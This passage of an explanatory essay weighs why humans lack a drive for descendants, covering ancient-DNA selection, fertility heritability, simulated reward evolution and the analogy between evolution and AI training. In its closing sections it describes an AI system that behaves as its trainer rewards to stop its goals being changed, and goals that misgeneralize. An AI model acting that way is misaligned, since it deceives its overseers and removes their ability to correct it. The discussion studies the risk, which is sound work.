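The longing for a baby also changes quickly. Rotkirch reports that far fewer Finns said in 2023 than in 2007 that they had ever felt it, and genes cannot have caused such a drop in sixteen years. The motives closest to an abstract goal are therefore mixtures of affection for children, concern for approval and ideas learned from other people, and none of them is good evidence of retargeting.

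### The last ten thousand years

Ancient DNA shows more directly how much selection has changed people since farming began. Akbari, Perry and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years (*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, 2026). They looked for genetic variants whose frequency had steadily risen or fallen by more than migration and chance could explain. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had very probably acted. The favoured variant typically had an advantage of just under 1% a generation.

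These 479 places were three to eight times as likely as comparable ones to affect the blood and immune system. They were no more likely than expected by chance to affect psychiatric traits, and the excess for behavioural traits was too small to distinguish from chance. But behaviour depends on many variants with tiny effects, which a test of one variant at a time can miss. So Akbari and colleagues also added up the effects of many variants on each of 563 traits, using effects measured in people alive today. Over ten thousand years, the totals for schizophrenia and smoking fell by 0.74 and 0.68 of a standard deviation, while the total for scores on intelligence tests rose by 0.74.

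Bronze Age Europeans did not smoke tobacco or take intelligence tests, so selection must have acted on something else that the same variants affect. Akbari and colleagues note that the variants linked to higher test scores overlap heavily with those linked to less type 2 diabetes. Selection may have acted on metabolism and shifted the totals for other traits as a side effect. Lists of selected genes have also been unreliable. Of 38 places in the genome identified by at least one of five earlier scans, only 18 passed the new test. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, used different methods on 7,244 people from five regions of the world and found only 31 clear signals of selection.

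If the behavioural results hold up, selection adjusted the strength of mental traits through hundreds of small changes in about 350 generations. The schizophrenia result disappears only after the 825 places in the genome that contribute most to it are removed from the analysis. The twelve traits that Akbari and colleagues discuss in detail do not include wanting children, so their work cannot show whether that wish became stronger.

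### What contraception changed

Before people could easily prevent births, a woman who liked sex but was indifferent to babies would have had about as many children as one who longed for them. Some couples abstained or withdrew, but reliable contraception let people have sex for decades without having children, so inherited differences in wanting children began to have a much larger effect on how many they had.

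If this is right, genes should explain more of the differences in family size after birth control spread than before. Selection tends to reduce inherited variation in traits close to fitness, because variants that raise fitness replace the others, so the heritability of family size should once have been low. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reports that among Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910, this heritability rose from near zero before the fall in birth rates to between 0.4 and 0.5 during it. *The Biodemography of Fertility* (Mills and Tropf, 2015) describes a similar rise among 100,000 pairs of siblings born in the Dutch province of Zeeland between 1810 and 1870. The rise was clearest for women in towns and in places with a liberal religious climate, where they presumably had more choice.

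The variants responsible must already have existed, since new mutations could not have become common so quickly. They had evidently made little difference to reproduction, or selection would have removed those that reduced it. This fits the view that, in ancestral settings, people who wanted children more than their neighbours did gained little reproductive advantage. But strict customs about marriage and family size could also have hidden their effect in the nineteenth century, so the evidence about foragers is indirect.

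Later estimates of the heritability of family size mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.4. The usual method compares identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the variants that differ between people. In Danish twins born in the 1950s, the correlation in family size was about 0.30 for identical pairs and 0.13 for fraternal pairs, which implies a heritability of about 0.3. Tropf, Stulp and colleagues (2015), in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, instead compared the DNA of 6,758 British and Dutch women who were not close relatives. Common variants explained only 10% of the differences in family size, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. This method misses rare variants, while in family studies the effects of a shared upbringing can look genetic, so the true heritability is probably between the two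 estimates.

Some of the inherited difference concerns motives. Among Danish twins, the heritability of the age at which they reported first trying to conceive was 0.35 for men and 0.52 for women. In American studies, the heritability of the number of children people want or expect ranges from 0.24 to 0.76. Mills and Tropf also describe an American study in which genes affected family size partly through the number of children people wanted. But only about 10% of the genetic variation in the Danish twins' family size was related to the age at which they first tried to conceive.

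Much of the rest may concern the body. Mathieson and colleagues (2023), in *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection*, searched the DNA of 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 places linked to family size or childlessness. These also affect the age of puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis and the age of menopause. One lies in the FADS genes, which help the body make certain fats, and selection has acted on it for thousands of years. However, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* notes that researchers have found no inherited difference in the ability to conceive in populations without contraception, which suggests that the body matters less than these results imply. Studies of childlessness do not settle this because, as *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* acknowledges,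 their data did not distinguish people who chose to be childless from people who could not conceive.

### The breeder's equation

As with the mice that Garland bred for running, children inherit only part of their parents' difference from the average. Breeders write this as:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*R* is the change in the average, *h*² is the heritability, and *S* is the selection differential. The selection differential is the parents' average, counting each parent once per child, minus the average of their whole generation.

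Suppose 100 women have 200 children between them. Fifteen women have none, 16 have one, 35 have two, 24 have three, 8 have four and 2 have five. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1.5. Large families produce more children, so the average child comes from a larger family than the average woman has. Counting each mother's family size once for each of her children gives a total of 16 × 1 + 35 × 4 + 24 × 9 + 8 × 16 + 2 × 25, or 550, and dividing by 200 gives 2.75. The selection differential is the difference between 2.75 and 2, or 0.75, and it always equals the variance divided by the mean. If the heritability is 0.2 and fathers vary as much as mothers, the next generation will average 2.15 children, 0.15 more than their parents, provided nothing else changes.

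The figures for real populations are similar. The table uses the means and variances that Tropf and colleagues report for women aged 45 or over. It also includes the distribution that Collins and Page assume in their forecast, in which the variance equals the mean.

| Population | Mean | Variance | Selection differential | Rise if *h*² = 0.1 | Rise if *h*² = 0.2 | Rise if *h*² = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
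| Worked example | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| British women | 2.07 | 1.46 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Dutch women | 2.25 | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Collins and Page's assumption, for a mean of 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The formula would fail if large families led to fewer grandchildren, for example because parents could not afford to give so many children a good start in life. That does not seem to happen in rich countries. Collins and Page cite a Swedish study which found that the same genes influence the number of children and the number of grandchildren. They also cite Danish data on people born in 1968 and 1969, in which those with four or more siblings were 8.8% of the group but had 15.1% of its children by the end of 1994. The Danes were only about 26 by then, so this figure partly reflects people from large families having children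 earlier, and may overstate the difference in final family size.

### Why family size fell anyway

The formula predicts only the change that selection causes through inherited differences, and new conditions can change family size far more. *Resources modify the associations between kin and fertility in historical Finland* reports that, among Finns born between 1752 and 1879, married people who had any children had about six. If a population's average fell from six children to two over four generations while selection added 0.15 of a child per generation, or 0.6 in total, new conditions would have lowered the average by 4.6 instead of 4.

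Contraception, schooling and paid work for women, the cost of raising children and the example of friends all changed at once, and they affected people regardless of which genetic variants they carried. These changes and selection have pushed the timing of births in opposite directions. Tropf and colleagues estimated a genetic correlation of −0.62 between a woman's age at her first birth and her number of children, so selection should be favouring variants that lead to earlier births. Yet since the 1970s the average age at first birth has risen by four or five years in nearly all European countries. Tropf and colleagues compare this to height in the United States, where selection has slightly favoured shorter people while better food and health care made each generation taller.

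The environment can also change which genes matter. A variant that led to early marriage in 1950 may have no effect where few people marry young. The heritability of British women's age at first birth was about 0.4 for those who started families in the 1950s and 1960s, but low for those who started at the end of the Second World War or in the economic crises of the 1970s and 1980s. Selection cannot produce a large change if it favours different variants every generation.

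### Forecasts of a recovery

Some researchers expect selection to eventually raise birth rates. Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, proposed that a then-recent rise in birth rates in rich countries was the start of a broad recovery. This prediction has not held up so far. In Finland, for example, the rate fell from about 1.9 children per woman in 2010 to about 1.3 in 2023.

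Collins and Page later added a heritability of 0.3 in fertility to the United Nations' population model. It then projects a world average of 2.21 children per woman at the end of this century, compared with 1.82 without heritability, and a population of 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. The difference is largest in rich regions, with Europe at 2.46 children per woman instead of 1.83. Their assumption about the spread of family sizes makes selection about 40% to 55% stronger than in the British and Dutch samples, so these figures are probably too high even if conditions stay the same.

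Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that the most fertile groups are having smaller families too. Comparing women born from the 1950s to the 1980s, they found a decline in 46 of 48 mostly poorer countries and in all 16 groups of Indian women they examined. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but both averages fell by about 20% between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. They also point out that in Collins and Page's model, birth rates always rise after a country completes its transition to small families, which has not happened in rich countries over the past half century.

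Their own model shows how a population can shrink although children take after their parents. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, and 80% of those daughters become like their mothers. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, and 75% of those become like their mothers. Each high-fertility woman therefore has only 0.96 daughters of her own type, and the few daughters of low-fertility women who become high-fertility do not quite make up the loss. In the long run, three quarters of women are high-fertility, yet the population shrinks by about 1.3% a generation.

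Fixed percentages like these describe upbringing better than genes. As a genetic variant becomes more common, more fathers carry it too, so daughters become more likely to inherit it. Arenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and give another version, with two sexes and changing percentages, in which the population also declines. Their argument shows that a recovery is not inevitable. A co-author of the Collins and Page paper largely conceded this in a comment on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. He called heritability a force acting against the decline and said that whether birth rates would return to replacement level was a fair question. If conditions stopped changing for several centuries, selection would probably raise birth rates a good deal, but nothing in the past two centuries suggests that conditions will stop changing.

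Birth rates could recover without people coming to want descendants. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* reports that the genetic variants linked to large families are also linked to fewer years of education. Selection now favours a variant that makes a woman leave school early, forget her contraceptive pills or feel strongly drawn to babies, just as it favours one that makes her want grandchildren. Changes like the first three are much easier to produce, and probably account for nearly all the inherited variation in motives that selection can act on.

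A true wish for descendants could now increase a man's number of children far more than it once could. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered Jonathan Meijer to stop donating sperm after he had fathered at least 550 children. If one man in a million had a variant that made him do the same, and half his sons inherited it, each carrier would have well over 100 sons who also carried it. After two generations more than 1% of men would carry it, unless clinics or courts stopped them. Sperm banks have existed on a large scale for only about fifty years and their records are private, so nobody could yet be sure of seeing such families. But the gain is so large that even a very rare variant of this kind should soon become noticeable.

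## Simulated evolution of rewards with no earlier drives

Researchers can't rerun human evolution with an ancestor that has no drives, but they can do something similar on a computer. They give the same learning program many different rewards and find out which one leads to the most fitness. The program, called an agent, uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns from reward much as animals do. Engineers normally write the reward themselves, but in these experiments a search or simulated evolution finds it.

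### How the search works

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate two things that engineers usually treat as one. A fitness function scores an agent's whole life, for example by counting its meals. A reward function gives the agent a number at each moment, and the agent learns from those numbers without ever seeing its fitness score. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

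*r*\* = the *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *h* is the life history of an agent that learns from reward *r*, *F*(*h*) is the fitness score of that life, and E is the average over many environments and chance outcomes.

The candidate rewards always include fitness itself, so the winner cannot do worse than a fitness reward. The simulations test whether another reward does better, and by how much. Each candidate starts from scratch, in agents with no older drives and no later traits that depend on them. If a proxy wins, the reason therefore cannot be lock-in, a shortage of generations or the order in which things evolved.

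Robson points out that people have too few children to learn from, which is one reason to expect proxies to do well. *Learning and evolution* adds that evolution might be able to turn some of the sensations an individual constantly receives into signals to learn from.

### Water and boxes

In the first of their 2009 experiments, Singh and colleagues ran agents for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid, which walls divided into four rooms. One corner had food and another had water, and the corners differed from one environment to the next. Eating raised fitness by one. Drinking did not raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it became thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation and updates it after every step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward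 functions, each of which assigned a reward to every combination of hunger and thirst.

The winning reward function gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 to one that was only hungry, and 0.5 or 1 in the rare moments after a meal. Drinking therefore raised a hungry agent's reward, although water adds no fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness reward penalised thirst, and the best penalty, 0.04, lay in a narrow range. With too large a penalty, agents spent so much time avoiding thirst that they ate too little. A small penalty probably helps because relief comes as soon as the agent drinks, whereas an agent with a fitness reward has to learn the value of water from a meal many steps later.

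Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this experiment with rewards evolved as small computer programs. The evolved rewards did better than both the fitness reward and the earlier winner, so the result does not depend on the coarse list of candidates. Giving the programs access to up to four meaningless variables barely slowed their evolution.

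The other 2009 experiment had two boxes instead of food and water. When food was available, a closed box always contained some, but it escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate on the next step. In one version, agents lived for 10,000 steps and food was always available. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, like a childhood in which nothing affects reproduction. In both versions, the best of 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. Where food came late, agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and could feed as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for fitness had to learn how to open boxes then.

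The size of the reward also changed. A hungry agent gained 0.12 to 0.25 when a box came open if food was available from the start, but only 0.04 if food came late. The two versions differ in lifespan as well as in the timing of food, so comparing them does not show the effect of lifespan alone. Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, their longer account of this work, that proxies help here because lives are too short for agents to learn the best behaviour. A simple fitness reward would be enough, they say, in an unchanging world with a long enough life and a suitable learning method.

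### A planner with a wrong world model

A longer life does not help if the agent has a limitation that practice cannot remove. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues used a 3-by-3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the agent ate it, a new one appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could see a worm only when they were on the same square.

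This agent planned by updating its world model at each step and working out what would be best to do if the model were right. The model did not account for where the agent had already looked, so after finding a worm in one place, the agent expected to find another there, although the next worm was always somewhere else.

The candidate rewards mixed a reward for eating with a reward for novelty. The novelty reward for an action was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* was the number of steps since the agent had last taken that action in the same situation. It was 0 for an action the agent had just taken and 0.9 for one it had last taken ten steps ago. The best mixture gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight as eating.

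In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ran the same task for 200,000 steps instead of 10,000. They also added a planner that kept track of which corridor ends it had visited since its last worm. The table gives the average number of worms per 1,000 steps.

| Agent | Run of 10,000 steps | Run of 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a reward for eating only | 0.11 | 0.01 |
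| Agent that moves at random | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Planner with the best mixture of eating and novelty | 40.9 | 74.5 |
| Planner with the better world model | not tested | 115.3 |

The planner with only a fitness reward did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It ate about one worm in 10,000 steps and fewer than two in 200,000, because it reasoned correctly from a false belief and kept going back to the wrong place. Adding a reward for novelty made up for much of the error without correcting the belief. But the planner with the better world model ate about 55% more worms than the planner with the best mixture of rewards, so improving an agent's beliefs can be worth more than improving its rewards.

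### Lifting the limits

Sorg and colleagues also varied how far ahead the agent could plan. They used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm, and they searched for the best reward separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9 steps. With a depth of 0, the agent moved at random whatever its reward, so no reward helped. With a depth of 8 or more, it could plan a route to the worm from any square, and rewarding only eating worked as well as any other reward. Between these extremes, adding a reward for novelty helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that agents without limits never benefit from proxies, so proxies have less room to help as agents become more capable.

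These comparisons leave out the computation needed to find a good reward. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, counted this search as part of the agent's own computing time. An outer learner tried different rewards and judged them by the real objective, while an inner planner pursued whichever reward the outer learner chose. On a small foraging grid, this arrangement beat an ordinary planner when each decision had to take less than about 0.22 milliseconds. With more time the ordinary planner did better, and it behaved optimally when it looked 11 steps ahead.

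The ordinary planner caught up at about 8 milliseconds on a larger grid. But when planners had to learn their own world model of that grid, the outer learner kept its advantage at every setting tested. In a taxi-driving task, by contrast, the outer learner did poorly once the planner had to learn its model. So the advantage of proxies usually shrank as computing time increased, at a rate that depended on the task and the quality of the world model.

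Animals do not bear the burden of the search in the same way, because it happened through selection in earlier generations and newborns inherit the result. Proxies should therefore remain useful in animals for longer than the 2012 experiments suggest.

In the foraging experiments, the best rewards still included one for eating, which was what the fitness score counted. In the worm task, for example, the search also tried a reward for novelty alone, which did worse. Human drives, by contrast, seem to work without much of a wish for descendants. An experiment with the board game Othello comes closer to the human case. Bratman and colleagues gave the inner planner a reward that depended only on which squares held its own and its opponent's pieces, with no term for winning. The outer learner adjusted the value of each square according to the results of 30,000 games. Given the same computing time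 and the same fixed opponent, the planner rewarded only for squares scored better than one rewarded for winning. The planners simulated at most 25 moves ahead, so for much of the game on the full-sized board, their simulations stopped before the end, where wins are decided.

### Rewards that evolve without a judge

In all these experiments, a program or outer learner compared the candidates and kept the best, whereas natural selection works only through births and deaths. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether organisms could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Each of their learning organisms inherited two neural networks. One evaluated how good the organism's situation was and did not change during its life. The other chose the organism's actions, and the organism adjusted this second network to do more of whatever improved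 the first network's evaluation.

Populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both evolution and learning than with either alone. Ackley and Littman then ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out. The inborn judgement could respond only to what the organism sensed. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning cannot improve an animal's behaviour without some inborn evaluation of this kind, and that the evaluation has to evolve along with the behaviours it evaluates.

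In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) used a similar approach with modern learning methods. Their agents moved around a flat world looking for food, which gave them energy. Agents with more energy were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. A child received 40% of its parent's energy and a slightly mutated copy of the parent's reward function, but none of what the parent had learned. The reward function had two weights, one for eating and one for the strength of the agent's movements. Both started near zero, so the first agents had almost no drives.

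Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each. The reward for eating became positive in every run and was usually large. The reward for movement became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, but strongly positive in the other two. They had not expected the positive values for movement, and guess that a liking for movement helps newborns explore before they have found any food. If so, this liking is another proxy that makes up for inexperience, though it could also waste energy in adults that already know how to forage.

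In a smaller world with denser food, agents ate more than four times as much per step, and the reward for eating stayed small. Almost no rewards evolved when the food was always in the centre of the world. When the food moved from corner to corner, rewards evolved again, and the reward for movement was mostly negative in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya attribute the weak results in the easy worlds to weak selection, because even agents with poor rewards found enough to eat.

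The speed of this evolution is weak evidence of how quickly hominins could have evolved a new goal. The simulation already connected food and movement to reward, so selection only had to set two numbers, which is like changing the strength of an existing drive.

More recent simulations allow a wider range of rewards. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) adds predators and lets agents inherit rewards that depend on what they sense as well as what they eat. In *Habitats* (2026), reward functions evolve as computer programs that can base rewards on earlier events in an agent's run. The researchers train a new agent for each new program.

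### Rewarding births directly

Neither the winning rewards in these experiments nor the fitness rewards they beat were for having descendants. Singh and colleagues note that they could have counted births instead of meals. But an agent can sense a birth when it happens, just as it can sense a meal, so a reward for births would still respond to a cue.

*Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026) rewards its agents for reproducing. They get a reward of 0.2 when they divide, are also rewarded when their energy rises, and lose 0.5 if they starve. They learn only from the immediate result of each action, so a successful division can encourage them to divide again even when repeated division has bad consequences later. To avoid this, an agent would also need to care what became of its offspring.

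*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewards closer to inclusive fitness. One gives an agent a point for every living genotype related to its own, weighted by genetic similarity. Another gives a point for each birth and takes one away for each death, with the same weighting. The simulation calculates the similarity, so the agent does not have to identify its relatives or form any idea of them, whereas a hominin would have had to do both.

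Proxy goals can therefore be best for a limited learner that never had older drives, which agrees with the mathematical models of Samuelson and Swinkels. This makes it plausible that hominins would have had proxy goals whether drives or intelligence evolved first, but the simulated agents are too simple to show that this is why people have them. The agents live on small grids, learn almost everything from their own experience, and never form the idea of a descendant. A human forager might have depended less on proxies because she could learn from her neighbours and foresee events years ahead, or more because she had to understand a far more complicated world.

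The experiments also searched for a new reward at each level of ability, whereas hominins became better at planning when they already had rewards that suited less capable ancestors. A closer test would let rewards evolve in agents that can plan only two or three steps ahead, then gradually improve their planning and see whether selection moves their rewards towards fitness itself.

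## Whether proxy goals came from drives arriving first

Nobody has tested whether the order mattered, so any view on it rests on indirect evidence. Everyone in the debate accepts that the main drives are far older than general reasoning, but they disagree about what people would want if reasoning had evolved first.

Yudkowsky's account implies that proxy goals arose because drives came before planning, which evolved as a way to get rewards that already existed. On that view, a species that could reason before it had many drives might have come to want descendants and to treat food and sex as means of having them. Turner's argument implies that the order made no difference, since genes could not have located the idea of a descendant in the brain no matter when that idea appeared. The simulations in which proxy rewards won without any older drives support the same conclusion. David Udell, who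 writes on AI alignment, claims instead that having drives first brought human wants closer to fitness than they would otherwise have been.

### Udell's argument

Udell asks why human wants are not even further from inclusive fitness. People don't maximise it, but they want sex and children and they protect their families, which is roughly in line with it. He answers that evolution shaped these wants while our ancestors were too simple to resist. If they had been much smarter, he writes, they "might have overridden evolution while having just about any utility function". By the time *Homo sapiens* took control, its wants had already formed.

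The idea comes from a worry about training AI systems. A system that understands its training might do whatever the trainer rewards in order to stop the training from changing its goals. The trainer could not then tell from its behaviour what those goals were, and so could not correct them.

Suppose a clever hominin wants the world to contain as many canoes as possible, including after her death. She works out that this requires children who share the wish, so she raises as many as a woman who wants descendants for their own sake. Selection favours neither woman, because they leave the same number of children. If 99 people in 100 love canoes in this way, selection will not change that proportion.

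But most wants are not like this. If she only wants to paddle canoes herself, children get in the way, and her cleverness helps her avoid having them. Suppose such people raise two children for every three raised by people who want descendants, and that children always take after their parents. The ratio of people who want descendants to paddlers then grows by half each generation. If it starts at 1 to 99, people who want descendants outnumber paddlers after 12 generations, or a little over three centuries. Selection depends on actual births, which a creature cannot fake in the way an AI system might fake good behaviour.

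Intelligence therefore protects odd wants from selection only if those wants extend beyond the creature's own life, or if the species changes its conditions faster than selection can respond. Humans have done the latter, most obviously with contraception. Udell seems right that a species will live for centuries by whatever wants it has when its culture speeds up, and by then selection had long been fitting human drives to foraging. His alternative, a species with arbitrary wants, is less convincing because such a species would have had to survive until its culture sped up, and foragers who did not care about food or their young would have died out first. Having drives before intelligence probably did bring human wants closer to fitness, but "just about any utility function" exaggerates how far from fitness they might otherwise have been.

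Udell could be right even if humans also have proxy goals because their drives evolved before their intelligence, since the two claims involve different comparisons. Udell compares humans with a clever species whose wants selection had barely shaped. The claim about order depends on comparing humans with a species that could already reason when selection shaped its wants.

### If reasoning had come first

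Suppose a lineage could already reason about causes and form the idea of a surviving child when it had only a few crude rewards, such as relief from pain. It would need some rewards, because a creature with none would have no reason to do anything, however well it could think. Suppose also that selection then acted on the lineage's motives for tens of millions of years. The table shows what each explanation of why humans lack a wish for descendants predicts about this lineage.

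| Explanation | What would probably have happened | How much the order matters |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Few traits would have depended on older drives, so selection could have built motivation around surviving children | It is the cause |
| Too few generations | Selection would have had time to build a wish for descendants, though simple rewards for cues would have spread first | It matters in part |
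| Genes cannot aim a drive at a learned idea | Rewards would have attached to cues, as they did in humans | Hardly at all |
| No fitness gain | Rewards for cues would have evolved to make up for poor knowledge, and a wish for descendants would have added little to them | Hardly at all |

Under the lock-in explanation, the order in which traits evolved matters because later traits came to depend on the earliest motives. It predicts that those motives would have persisted whatever they were. If reasoning had developed around relief from pain, for example, later traits would have come to depend on that. It does not predict that a different order would have made the lineage want descendants.

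If selection failed to re-aim human drives because it had too few generations, the length of time matters more than whether drives or reasoning came first. A species that reasoned first but had only 11,000 generations to develop its motives would have been as short of time as the hominins, and it would also have lacked hunger and fear. The order still affects how much selection had left to do, because hominins already had drives that worked and only needed a desire for the abstract goal added.

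The row for no fitness gain needs more explanation, because a creature with hardly any drives would gain a lot from a wish for descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels's example shows why lineages might still end in nearly the same place whether the drive or the wish came first. When refusing succeeds one time in six, a lineage that began with the drive would gain almost nothing by adding the wish, whereas one that began with the wish could add the drive and improve its success by about 21%.

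The order in which the drive and the wish evolved could still matter. In the version of the example where a weak wish adds nothing to the drive, even a slight drive immediately benefits a lineage with only the wish. Selection could then reach the best mixture by small steps from the wish but not from the drive, so the order would be one cause of the wish's absence even without lock-in. This effect is less likely in an animal with several drives that often nearly balance.

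Korb and Brumley's simulation comes closest to a direct test. A proxy goal evolved whether rewards or prediction began to evolve first, though the order changed the goal's strength. The agents' wish to reproduce was fixed, so the simulation cannot show whether order affects it.

Some drives have to develop before reasoning in each person's life, whatever order the two evolved in. A newborn must suckle and cry years before it can think about descendants, so even a species that had always reasoned would need infants who respond to cues. Sexual desire develops at puberty, when children can reason well and many know where babies come from. It still responds to faces and bodies, and few teenagers hope that it will lead to a baby. Being able to reason before a drive develops is evidently not enough to aim the drive at an idea. However, the genes behind puberty are far older than hominins, so this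 does not show what selection would have built in a lineage that could reason before its drives evolved.

### How much the hominin period shows

Selection acted on hominins for thousands of generations after they could think about surviving children, but it did not attach a separate drive to that idea. This is evidence against the hypothesis that selection readily ties drives to any useful idea people have. Suppose someone gives this hypothesis a 50% chance of being true, and thinks the chance of finding no such drive today is 10% if it is true and 100% if it is false. Learning that there is no such drive should lower her confidence in the hypothesis to about 9%.

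But all four explanations predict the absence, so it gives little reason to prefer one to another. It also doesn't isolate the effect of drives arriving first, because hominins had their old drives throughout.

Motives that appeared or grew stronger during the hominin period are a better test. If people have proxy goals because drives came before reasoning, the newest motives should be the most abstract, since selection shaped them in minds that could already reason to some extent. They don't seem to be. The wish for admiration responds to attention and praise, and the longing for a baby responds to a new relationship or a friend's newborn. Someone who thinks order was the cause can fairly reply that selection made these motives out of older ones, as the wish for admiration seems to have come from the drive for rank, and that no human motive has ever started from scratch in a reasoning mind.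 But this reply makes the claim very hard to test, because every animal that can reason already has drives.

Critics of comparisons between evolution and AI rightly point out that hominins had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection had nothing to attach a drive to. This does not apply to the simpler goal of having surviving children, since a mother 100,000 years ago knew which children were hers and whether they were alive.

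A desire for descendants might also have been too unreliable a guide to be useful. Men could be wrong about which children were theirs, and false beliefs about first milk could lead a careful mother to harm her baby. Doubts about paternity cannot fully explain why the desire did not evolve, since a variant that affected only women could have spread through their advantage alone. Women knew which children were theirs, but they knew less reliably how to help them. This supports the view that the desire brought no gain, but not the view that humans have proxy goals because drives evolved before reasoning. The same false beliefs would have misled a species that evolved reasoning first, and it would have needed drives to correct them.

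### Language models and the comparison with evolution

Developers train language models in the opposite order. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large amount of text, and in doing so it learns concepts such as honesty and human welfare. Developers then train it towards chosen behaviour. Some writers on AI conclude that language models may avoid the human pattern, since the concept already exists when training starts to shape the goal. One defender of the comparison with evolution agrees that the order is reversed but expects this to make things harder, because the model's knowledge of the world becomes mixed up with whatever serves as its rewards.

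Pope, who defended Turner's argument against Miller, thinks the comparison between evolution and AI training is mistaken whether or not drives came first. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he responds to the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable while the methods for controlling their goals fail. He argues that each brain starts learning afresh at birth from its own rewards and prediction errors, neither of which measures fitness, so evolution did not train people in ancestral settings and then release them into cities. Assuming two updates a second for 20 years, Pope counts about 1.2 billion updates in each brain for every step that selection takes. On this view, a forager and an office worker are separately trained systems, and there is no reason to expect either to want inclusive fitness.

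The defender who thinks the reversed order makes things harder replies that language models also have two levels, with pretraining corresponding to evolutionary history and a model's reading of a prompt to a lifetime. One of Pope's readers asked whether the long written reasoning of newer models makes the resemblance closer. Another answered that developers can train on the content of that reasoning, whereas selection could not act directly on what a forager saw or thought.

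Kaj Sotala argues that selection never favoured fitness as such, only particular traits, which changed with conditions. For example, dark peppered moths did better than pale ones when soot blackened English cities, and pale moths recovered when the air became cleaner. People still want what selection favoured, including sex, having children and caring for them. Sotala also disputes the claim that contraception recently broke the link between sex and children. He suggests that an AI system trained only to care about human values might keep its goal more reliably than people do, because it would have fewer competing wants.

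Leo Gao, an AI researcher, replied that the comparison requires only that the same drives now have different results. He added that the target also moves in AI training. For example, a program that learns Go by playing against versions of itself needs new tactics as its opponents improve. Sotala accepted that a goal can have unintended results when conditions change, but rejected the stronger claim that human history shows the departure from the intended results will be extreme.

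Byrnes does not find the comparison with evolution useful either, but he draws a less reassuring lesson from learning within a lifetime. He imagines a designer called Ev who, 100,000 years ago, designed the brain's learning and inborn rewards together from scratch, with inclusive fitness as her aim. She included pain so people would avoid injury, and a taste for sugar so they would eat well. Their descendants still drink cola, explore video game worlds and take drugs to reduce the hunger she gave them.

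In Byrnes's story, no drive came before reasoning, yet people still have proxy goals. Ev could reward only what the body can detect, and she could not foresee what people would invent. The story illustrates well how proxy goals could arise whether drives or reasoning came first, though it assumes she could not have built in a wish for descendants. Byrnes applies the lesson to the future AI systems he expects, which would learn somewhat like brains, rather than specifically to today's language models.

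### Whether the cause was access or coverage

If people lack a drive aimed at descendants because genes could not connect a drive to that concept, language models differ from people in an important way. Gradient descent adjusts connections throughout a network, including those that hold a concept, according to how each affects the training score, so the developer does not need to know where the concept is. This is a reason to hope that training can aim models at abstract goals. The advantage comes mainly from the training method, but pretraining helps because a concept has to exist before training can connect anything to it.

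The hope is weaker if the cause was coverage, meaning that selection or training almost never separated the proxy from the goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviours are best for both in every training situation. It proves that such training may produce a system that pursues the wrong goal in new situations while remaining just as capable. Ancestral life was nearly ambiguous in this sense, because the planner and her neighbour did the same things on most days. Gradient descent cannot solve this problem by reaching the right concept, because the proxy gets the same training score.

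*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes simulated agents that learned to find cheese in small worlds. They did well where the intended goal and a proxy led to the same behaviour. Where the two led to different behaviour, agents that did badly by the intended goal tended to do well by the proxy, although the proxy had never been part of their training.

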